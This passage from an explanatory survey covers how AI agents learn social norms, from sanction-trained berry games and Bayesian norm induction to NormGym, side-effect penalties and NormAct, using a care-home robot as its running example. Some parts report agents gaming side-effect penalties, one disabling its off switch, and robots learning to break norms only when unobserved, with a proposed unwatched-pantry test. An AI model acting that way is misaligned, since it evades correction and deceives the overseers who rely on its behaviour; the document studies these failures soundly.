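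The agent then receives an extra reward for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for punishing when it does not:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5, \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5, \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish.} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. An agent earns the extra reward only for punishing, so its only reason to comply is that being punished by other agents lowers its reward.

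In one game, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster it grows, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and all of them have an incentive to eat rather than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free riders easy to spot. Agents can punish one another with a "zap", which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target.

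Small chance differences can grow into a norm. Suppose that early in training the agents zap grey agents on 4% of opportunities and coloured ones on 2%, with both kinds of opportunity equally common. Vinitsky and colleagues gave punishments and non-punishments equal total weight when training the classifier, so it flags whatever the group punishes more often than average, even if punishment is rare. Here it would give grey agents a score of about 0.57. Every agent now gains by zapping grey agents and loses by zapping coloured ones, so the gap between 4% and 2% widens. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

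Over 20 runs, the most common berry came to fill more than half the field on average, and the groups earned more reward than groups of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. Their agents zapped each other about as often as the ordinary agents did, so the gain must have come from choosing different targets. But some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers, so the method doesn't ensure that the norm agents agree on is a good one.

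Two further results, from a game about cleaning up pollution, are relevant to a robot in a building. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents, but worse than when sanctions were public. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed time, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then collapsed, possibly because once a group has stamped out a behaviour, nobody punishes it any more and the classifier stops labelling it as forbidden.

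The method counts silence as approval, so it would also record residents too frail to complain as approving of whatever the robot does.

### Why pointless norms can help

The residents glare at anyone who takes the wrong armchair, although swapping armchairs would harm nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls such norms "silly rules", which are rules where one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend hours a day making and repairing arrows, but on nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke even the feathers, which seems to do nothing for the arrow. The one man who makes his arrows too long and too colourful is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village. A robot that copied only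 the useful steps in making arrows would therefore break a norm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members of a group learn whether it still enforces its important ones. In their simulations, two members meet, and an outsider may break a rule against one of them, the victim. The outsider complies only if the other member, the bystander, is someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members benefit from staying in the group only if more than half of its members are punishers, and they have to estimate this share from experience.

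Suppose a member estimates that 60% of the community punishes violations, based on evidence worth only two observations, 1.2 for and 0.8 against. After the member meets one non-punisher, the estimate drops to $1.2/3 = 40\%$, and leaving the community starts to look sensible. If nine in ten encounters concern silly rules, the member gets about nine harmless observations for each one with something at stake, so a single bad experience is less likely to mislead the member.

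The researchers ran 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In the first setup, 60% of members were punishers, but members were unsure of the share. When punishers could signal with little sacrifice that they would act, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten encounters involved silly rules survived the full 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. When members were already confident in their estimates of the share, silly rules were only a burden.

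These simulated members update beliefs by a formula. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), tests a related idea with agents trained from scratch by reward. Eight agents at a time gather berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, further berries are worth only 1 point. The researchers compared three conditions:

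- With no taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came too long after the cause.
- With a taboo on the poisonous berry, an agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others. Punishing a marked agent cost it 35 points and earned the punisher a net 15, while punishing an unmarked agent cost the punisher 20.
- With an additional silly taboo, eating one of the harmless colours had the same social consequences.

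Eating a harmless forbidden berry earns an agent 4 points and being punished loses it 35, so avoiding the berry raises its score only if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. The agents therefore had to become good at punishing before they had a reason to comply. Punishments of marked agents rose at first, then fell as agents ate fewer forbidden berries.

With the second taboo, agents avoided the poison better throughout training. Some groups with only one taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no group with two did. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) attribute the benefit to the extra opportunities a silly rule gives agents to learn enforcement. But every justified punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, and the groups with two taboos earned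 more in total only in the middle stages of training.

The game itself determined which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. It shows how agents can learn to enforce and obey an existing norm, but a robot new to a care home first has to find out what the norms are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the robot should learn which norms are silly, so that it breaks those first when it can't comply with them all. They also ask whether people would lose confidence in their important norms if many robots ignored the silly ones.

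### Inferring norms from what people do

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use an agent that plans with a model of its environment and reasons explicitly about which norms exist. This approach requires far less experience than learning from reward.

The setting is a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several agents, each with its own reward. The augmented version adds each agent's beliefs about the norms and a cost for breaking the ones it believes in. Write $P(\nu)$ for an agent's belief that norm $\nu$ exists, $C(\nu)$ for the cost of violating it, and $\nu(h)$ for an indicator that is 1 if the agent's history $h$ violates the norm and 0 otherwise. The agent's reward becomes

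$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\, C(\nu)\, \nu(h) .$$

The agent starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, generated from templates. Some are prohibitions, such as "don't take apples from someone else's land", and others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps". Each has an initial probability of 0.05.

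The agent then assumes that everyone else knows and follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. This assumption is often false, but it means the agent does not have to work out what each person believes. The agent can pool its observations of everyone and look for behaviour that self-interest alone does not explain.

After each observed action $a$ in state $s$, it updates every candidate separately:

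$$P(\nu \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)}{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu) + P(a \mid \neg\nu)\,(1 - P(\nu))}, \qquad P(a \mid \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)} .$$

$Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action to a person who follows norm $\nu$. Suppose the common room is worth 0.2 more to a carer than the side corridor, and that breaking a norm costs 1. If there is no norm against crossing, the carer takes the corridor with probability $1/(1+e^{0.2}) \approx 0.45$. If there is one, the corridor is better by 0.8, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. Seeing one carer take the corridor raises the robot's belief in the norm to

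$$\frac{0.69 \times 0.05}{0.69 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.95} \approx 0.075 .$$

After 14 such detours, the belief exceeds 0.95. Because the norms are assumed to be shared, 14 carers who each pass once count as much as one carer who passes 14 times.

Finally, the agent has to act while it is still unsure which norms hold. Considering every possible combination of norms would take too long, so Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, the agent complies with every norm whose probability is at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes tries out norms it is unsure about. It complies with each set for a while (10 steps in one experiment) before drawing again.

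In the first experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms while gathering apples and keeping a river clean. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the norms, whereas agents trained by reward need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden whenever the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty and so it never saw anyone move then. It also tended to miss an obligation to pay the cleaner, since the agents who had to pay often failed to reach the cleaner in time.

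Groups that followed the five norms earned more and kept more of their apple fields alive than groups with none. Oldenburg and Tan also replaced agents with inexperienced ones at regular intervals. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group could lose its obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. This was partly because an agent that sampled a new set of norms halfway through cleaning the river might stop, which left the others with less to learn from. In the last experiment, three learners that began with no norms came to share some by watching one another, many of them silly, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

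Nobody sanctions anybody in these experiments, but Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions could both provide evidence of a norm and motivate compliance. The evidence can be strong. If bystanders object to 60% of crossings when the norm exists and to 3% when it doesn't, three crossings that each draw an objection raise the robot's belief that the norm exists from 0.05 to about 0.998. The robot can learn from these objections even when someone else is crossing.

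### Fifty unfamiliar norms

NormGym tests whether agents can learn in this way. Most of its test subjects are planners built on language models, which may know many ordinary norms from their training text, so Li and colleagues invented 50 arbitrary ones. They fall into four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
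| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | People in orange shirts sit at the top left |

The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with other agents, who follow scripts. It has its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step. One scripted agent has not been given the norm, so the newcomer can see violations. At every step, the newcomer records its belief about the norm and its confidence in that belief. The researchers then freeze this belief and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a bank.

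The table gives percentages for joint success in the café (finishing the task without a violation) and task success alone.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 90.3 |
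| Deep reinforcement learning, simpler network | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, image-style network | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 99.7 |

Four smaller language models scored between 0% and 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty is working out the norm. The agents trained from scratch by reward did far worse than the best language models, even though they trained on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as long as the language models had.

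The human score of 88% is based on the best performance on each norm, which Li and colleagues report to show that the tasks are solvable. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. If every person had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The score therefore does not show that people in general do better than Claude Opus 5.

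The stronger models improved their beliefs quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, though they kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from seeing others comply. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that would have broken this norm, and none drew a cross. Every real violation draws a cross, so one of these moves was enough to refute the belief, but the model gave it up only when it received a penalty itself.

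The design of the agents' memory may partly explain this. Each model receives text listing its own past violations, but other agents' crosses appear only in the picture of the current step. A model that doesn't write down what it saw has no record of it later. The instructions also state that a norm may apply and ask the model to infer it, so NormGym does not test whether an agent would notice on its own that there is a norm to learn.

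Like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, the models inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, and 43% of its rules were spurious. In one case it described the correct way to queue but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. A care home robot that followed such rules would seldom offend anyone, but it might take strange detours.

Li and colleagues then tried to train the missing skill. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves were violations worked best, raising joint success from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes. Training it only to judge moves raised its accuracy at that task from 53.4% to 79.9% but left joint success at 0%. None of the training made the model noticeably better at revising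 its beliefs after watching others.

### Copying the norm or copying everything

A robot that learns by watching people has to work out which of their habits are norms. Suppose one nurse hums outside every bedroom and another carries a clipboard, but both knock. The robot can tell that only knocking is a norm because residents don't object when the first nurse has no clipboard or the second doesn't hum.

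Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested language-model agents on this problem in an online debate. A newcomer answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by reading other agents' reasoning. The other agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and otherwise reply "No response." A newcomer that could only remember past debates mostly failed to learn the 48 norms, even when it ran on a frontier model. Results improved when the researchers added a component that analyzes the community's messages and rewrites the newcomer's to match, though success varied widely between norms and models.

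They then gave individual community members quirks that nobody enforced. In one run the norm required a certain symbol, and some members also used a triangle or the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component inferred that every message needed all four. In general, the better a model followed the norm, the more quirks it copied. Showing the component which messages the community refused reduced the copying but did not stop it.

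The researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks such as writing a sonnet before the answer. The newcomers still copied the quirks, even though this left them less room for the norm and the question. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model for this component, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its norm-following. Young children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children did so less when copying put them at a disadvantage.

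NormGym gave a more favourable result on a similar test. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. One likely reason is that a red cross in NormGym marks a single move, whereas a refusal in the debate applies to a whole message and does not show what was wrong with it. Most human sanctions are closer to the refusal, like the nurse's frown in the corridor, which does not identify the charger as the problem.

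Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents should work out whether the community would still have disapproved of a response without one particular behaviour. The robot could test this by charging in the same place at noon, or in the laundry room at night, though each test risks another frown.

### Complying or escaping sanction

Even a robot that identifies the right behaviour may learn only to avoid disapproval. Köster and colleagues define compliance as avoiding behaviour that the group treats as punishable, and Vinitsky and colleagues describe it as a policy that avoids provoking disapproval. Neither definition distinguishes an agent that follows the norm from one that breaks it unnoticed.

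Cutting through the lunch queue saves the robot four steps. Suppose each step saved is worth 1 point and the only penalty is 5 points per complaint. If somebody complains every time, the robot goes round. If residents complain 60% of the time, the average penalty is only 3 points, so it cuts through. If it can recognise who complains, it will go round them and push in front of the others. Complaints then fall to zero, even though the quieter residents are worse off than before.

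The berry games partly hide this problem. In the game with the poisonous berry, an agent that breaks a taboo stays marked until another agent punishes it, so breaking the taboo out of sight does not help much. A robot that leaves the milk out is not marked in this way. In NormGym, the environment detects and penalises every violation, so an agent can escape penalties only by complying or, as the agents trained by reward sometimes did, by doing nothing.

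Oldenburg and Tan's design avoids the problem by basing the cost on the agent's belief in the norm, not on the sanction. A robot that is 95% sure of the queue norm and has a violation cost of 5 has an expected loss of 4.75 from cutting through, whether or not anyone would complain, so it always goes round. They argue that sanctions matter less for motivating machines than people, because designers can often build in the motivation to comply. This works if the designers control how the robot chooses its actions, but that is harder when a neural network has learned everything from reward.

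Testing an agent in unfamiliar layouts can show whether it has learned the norm itself or only particular places to avoid. Claude Opus 5's joint success fell only from 55.3% to 51.3% in such layouts, so it had learned something that applied beyond the original ones. The better of the two reward-trained agents fell from 12.7% to 2.0%, although it also had trouble finding its way in new places. Asking an agent to judge other people's behaviour is a similar test. Both tests measure what the agent knows, but an agent can know a norm and still break it when nobody is watching.

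How a robot responds to undeserved disapproval gives some evidence of whether it is following norms or only avoiding disapproval. If a resident shouts at the robot whatever it does, a robot that only avoids disapproval will stay away from his room, and he will get no lunch. A robot that has learned the norms has reason to keep delivering, because the resident also shouts at carers who do nothing wrong and nobody else joins in, which suggests that his shouting doesn't reflect a norm.

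The most direct way to test whether a robot has learned a norm or only how to escape sanction is to remove the people who sanction it. The test needs a norm that applies even when nobody is around, such as putting the milk back. A norm against driving past the television would not work, because doing so is fine when nobody is watching it. Staff could correct the robot whenever they see milk left out, then let it use the pantry alone at night. If it leaves the milk out only on those nights, it has learned to escape sanction. Someone has to check the pantry in the morning, but the result must not be used to train the robot, or it will learn that the milk gets checked.

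## Acting well where no norm has been stated

A robot can learn a norm from residents' disapproval only after someone has done something they disapprove of. Suppose a family leaves a tall vase of birthday flowers on the corridor floor. The robot has no rule about vases and no footage of people walking around one, and no resident has yet shown disapproval of a robot for knocking one over.

### Why every list of norms has gaps

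Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers cannot close such gaps by writing longer lists, because rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People who draft a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, and thinking each one through takes effort. They may also leave out a condition because no court could check it, or put off a decision until they know more. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Reward designers also have limited foresight and time, and there are some distinctions that no known method can teach an agent.

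Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them from what they know about their society. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase that appears in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She expects that her employer would charge her for the damage or stop hiring her, and she would probably feel ashamed. She also knows that nobody expects her to finish the job if her employer locks her out. Lawyers call these unwritten provisions implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the worker's knowledge as common sense about "what actions society will sanction".

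A robot rewarded per box has no such background, so it knocks over the vase if it is in the robot's direct path. Improving the part of the reward that designers can measure may even make the robot's behavior worse. Economists have shown that a teacher paid by test scores spends more time on test preparation and less on harder-to-measure goals such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that designers may need to reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed than they could, so that a much less reliable reward for accommodating other drivers has some effect.

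*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose designers cannot specify a correct reward for every possible output either. Language models have at least been trained on text that reflects everyday norms, such as not breaking vases. An agent trained from scratch by reward lacks this knowledge, so researchers first looked for a substitute for it.

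### Penalising disruption

The substitute is to leave things as they are unless the task requires otherwise. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for its effect on the surroundings:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}) .$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state that designers compare with the actual state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is a penalty weight. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for the eggs, but the few steps saved by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

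One simple measure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Its defect is that the first irreversible act incurs the full penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose counting how many states the agent has put out of its own reach:

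$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big) .$$

In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version also decreases as the number of steps in the trip increases.

Suppose the robot brings a crate of tins to the pantry and can lower the crate but not lift it again. The quickest way to finish is to drop it in the doorway. For simplicity, count only the 20 places where the robot might stand, five of them inside the pantry. A crate there cuts off those five, so $d_{RR} = 5/20 = 0.25$. Putting the crate on its shelf cuts off nothing but takes four more steps, which lose 1 point each. The robot therefore uses the shelf whenever $0.25\beta > 4$, or $\beta > 16$, even though it was given no rule about doorways.

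Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, generalises this idea. It measures how much an action changes the reward the agent could earn under each of a set of arbitrary reward functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that an action with large effects on many arbitrary objectives probably affects the true objective too. The usual form penalises gains as well as losses. In one of the 2018 tests, the agent disabled its off switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. However, penalising gains makes the agent less able to improve anything.

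### What the world should be compared with

The obvious baseline is the state of the home when the robot started work. Against this baseline, a resident eating lunch counts as a disruption, because the food cannot be restored. Krakovna and colleagues tested this problem in a simulation where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents trained by reward, with either a relative-reachability or an attainable-utility penalty, took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone.

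Designers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since it was switched on. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer interferes. But the agent may now undo its own good work. In another test, it earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt that was carrying it toward destruction. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt.

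The 2018 paper therefore recommends a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the new baseline has it off the belt too, so the agent has no incentive to put it back. To catch delayed damage, the method simulates what would happen if the agent stopped acting now.

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, showed how the stepwise baseline fails when an agent leaves a house to go to a shop. The agent has to open the door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase as soon as the door opens, so the agent incurs the penalty at that moment. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Similarly, the care-home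 robot would incur a penalty when it opened the fridge and would then leave it open.

The 2020 paper goes back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it can also encourage the agent to return the vase to the belt, because both actions bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. Counting only permanent losses avoids this problem, because an agent can still break a rescued vase later but cannot mend a broken one. But the robot may then ignore anything it could put right later, such as a mop left in the corridor.

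Any baseline of this kind also needs a definition of doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing at the next bend, so spilling coffee in the car would not count as a disruption when compared with that baseline.

The 2020 paper also gives a better reason for penalising disruption, which is that somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Its method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only as far as they would have been achievable had the agent done nothing. In small grid puzzles where the exact calculation was feasible, agents trained this way caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. In the largest puzzle, an agent could push three boxes into places from which it could not retrieve them. The exact calculation ran out of memory there, and an agent that used a neural network to estimate the future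 tasks caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no such reward.

### Counting other people's plans

The robot itself, rather than a crate, could block the pantry. When it has finished its round, it needs somewhere to stand, and the doorway is one step away while an alcove is three. From the doorway it can drive to all 20 places, so relative reachability without discounting is 0 and no value of $\beta$ will make it choose the alcove. Attainable utility and the future-task reward fail in the same way, because both measure what the robot could do next, not whether the carer waiting for the milk can get into the pantry.

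Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put her there. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind:

$$r_{\text{value}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s') .$$

Each $V$ is a guess about what someone might want to do next, expressed as the return they could expect from the final state $s'$, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weights on the agent's own reward and other people's, respectively.

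Suppose there is an even chance that the carer will want milk. She needs 4 steps if the doorway is clear and 12 if she has to go round through the kitchen. With $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma$ both at 1, the alcove scores $-3 - 2\alpha_2$ and the doorway scores $-1 - 6\alpha_2$. The robot uses the alcove if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.5.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested reward-trained agents in a small workshop with one key, which two agents both needed. When both worked at the same time, the results depended on $\alpha_2$ as follows:

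| Weight on the other agent | Learned behaviour | Own return | Other's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key loses the first agent one point and gives the second 90, so the first will return it even if it puts very little weight on the second's reward. Much everyday consideration is probably similar, in that a step or two of effort greatly benefits someone else. The case for large weights is weaker. In another example, an agent that cares ten times as much about a gardener as about itself gives up 50 points to put a fence round the garden, and the fence forces a third agent to take a longer route.

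Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how the method should get its guesses about other people. They also note that different people's returns may not be on the same scale. Because the future counts toward the agent's reward only when the agent finishes, it may have an incentive never to finish. They prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted and the agent always has some way to finish.

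Recent work has mostly refined the older penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the penalty weight during operation instead of fixing it beforehand, and obtains formal guarantees on the rate of violations. The adjustment matters because a badly chosen weight can ruin the task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) warns that attainable utility preservation may lower performance, which would tempt developers in a competitive market to compromise on safety.

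*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do one another favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. When favours were set up as traps, the penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents which later errors their work had caused seemed to work better, since they kept granting favours and chose safer ways to do them.

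The main objection to these methods is that disruption is a poor stand-in for wrongdoing, and better calibration does not answer it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, or that the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Breaking the vase has the same physical effect in both cases, but the right action differs. Even a penalty that counts harm to other people's plans misses norms that can be broken without such harm, like the residents' rule about who sits in which armchair. A small penalty would still be a reasonable backstop, since it catches problems nobody anticipated, such as the crate in the doorway.

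### Reading how people have left a room

A room that people use contains evidence of what they want. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it. Rohin Shah and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people arranged the place according to their preferences before the agent arrived, and uses that arrangement to derive an extra reward for avoiding side effects.

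An intact vase is stronger evidence that people care about it if they have crossed the room many times. Suppose that people who did not care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten, and people who did care would break it on one in a thousand. After 30 crossings, the chance that it is still intact is $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$ in the first case and $0.999^{30} \approx 0.97$ in the second. A robot that started out undecided should now be about 96% sure that people care, whereas after a single crossing it should be only 53% sure. If the vase is in a locked storeroom that nobody crosses, the robot can't infer anything from finding it intact.

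Inferring norms from the state of a space works well for norms about the condition of shared things. Staff in a care home are always putting things down, so a clear patch of floor in front of the fire door is probably deliberate. The robot can learn this on its first day, without first breaking the norm or needing footage of how people behave. But the method cannot recover norms about how people behave from moment to moment, because a queue leaves no trace once it has dispersed, and neither does a conversation that nobody interrupted.

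People also leave rooms in states they do not want. If the robot first sees the kitchen just after lunch, it may conclude that residents like dirty plates in the sink. Krakovna and colleagues also expect that where other people are active, the agent may try to stop them from changing anything, as it did with the sushi, because the method takes the starting state as its baseline. Designers also have to choose the features the method considers. If "vase intact" is not among them, the method cannot infer from an unbroken vase that people want it kept intact.

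### Recognising the norm from the scene

A new carer who sees a mop hanging on a hook knows to hang it back there after using it, without being told, because she knows what a hook is for. Language models are trained on text that mentions hooks and mops, so planners built on them might infer unstated norms in the same way.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three such planners, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 550 simulated scenes. The planner receives a first-person picture, a map that labels the objects in it, and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road. It answers with a list of actions, which the simulator carries out. In every scene, the planner can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm, and the instructions do not mention the norm. The eleven types of task include queueing, asking directions and borrowing a mop.

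The planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. The researchers then repeated every scene twice, first with a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and then with the rule itself. A classifier sorted the failures by type. The table gives percentages of all trials.

| Guidance | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached | Failed to recognise the norm | Gave up the goal or the norm for the other |
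|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 | 47.3 | 6.8 |
| Broad reminder | 43.9 | 34.5 | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| Rule stated | 63.8 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 21.9 |

A broad reminder raised compliance by 19 percentage points, even though it contains no information about the particular norm. In those extra cases, the planners must have been able to work out the norm but had not done so while pursuing the goal.

With Gemini 3 Pro alone, Zhao and colleagues compared more kinds of help:

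| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Broad reminder | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Hint from a small trained model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Rule stated | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

Describing the relevant facts, such as a marked crossing on the road, improved compliance almost as much as stating the rule, even though the crossing was already visible in the image. This suggests that the planner encodes the norm and detects the crossing, but does not connect the crossing to its next action.

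Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. People who knew the norm wrote the descriptions, so their choice of facts was a hint, and some descriptions were more explicit. The one about private rooms told the planner to consider whether it should enter a bedroom even though the door was open. The poor result for the database is also hard to interpret, because nobody checked whether the five norms it returned were relevant to the scene. That result shows only that this retrieval system did not help, and general knowledge of norms could still be useful.

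The hint in the fourth row came from a much smaller model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to name the norm from a picture and a goal. It was right in 67.3% of scenes. When they withheld the picture from the small model, the share of trials in which Gemini 3 Pro both reached the goal and followed the norm fell from 46.0% to 15.8%, so the hints depended on the picture.

The planners also failed in different ways that the averages do not show. Without guidance, no planner ever returned the mop or washed the plate it had eaten from, although they reached the goal in over 60% of those trials. Both norms require an action after the goal, and a run ends when the planner judges that its task is complete. Stating the rule raised compliance to 50.0% for the mop and 42.7% for the plate. On the road, telling the planners to use the crossing raised compliance only from 37.3% to 38.7%, so the difficulty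 there must lie in carrying out the norm rather than recognising it.

In an earlier test, *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models directly what the right thing to do was, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on videos that people had filmed from their own point of view. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it, for example when a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The gap is partly due to how the researchers built the test, since they kept only questions on which human validators agreed or whose answers they had settled themselves, and removed those that models could answer without the video. In a sample of 100 questions, over 70% of the models' errors were in reasoning about norms and under 25% were in perception.

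This seems to contradict NormAct, which attributes failures to the use of visual evidence rather than to knowledge of norms. The two results could both hold if models struggle to decide which of the things they see bear on which norm. Another comparison in EgoNormia supports this explanation. GPT-4o scored 39.8% with the video but only 21.0% with a detailed text description written by another model. General descriptions of a scene are evidently not enough, whereas NormAct's descriptions identified the facts that mattered.

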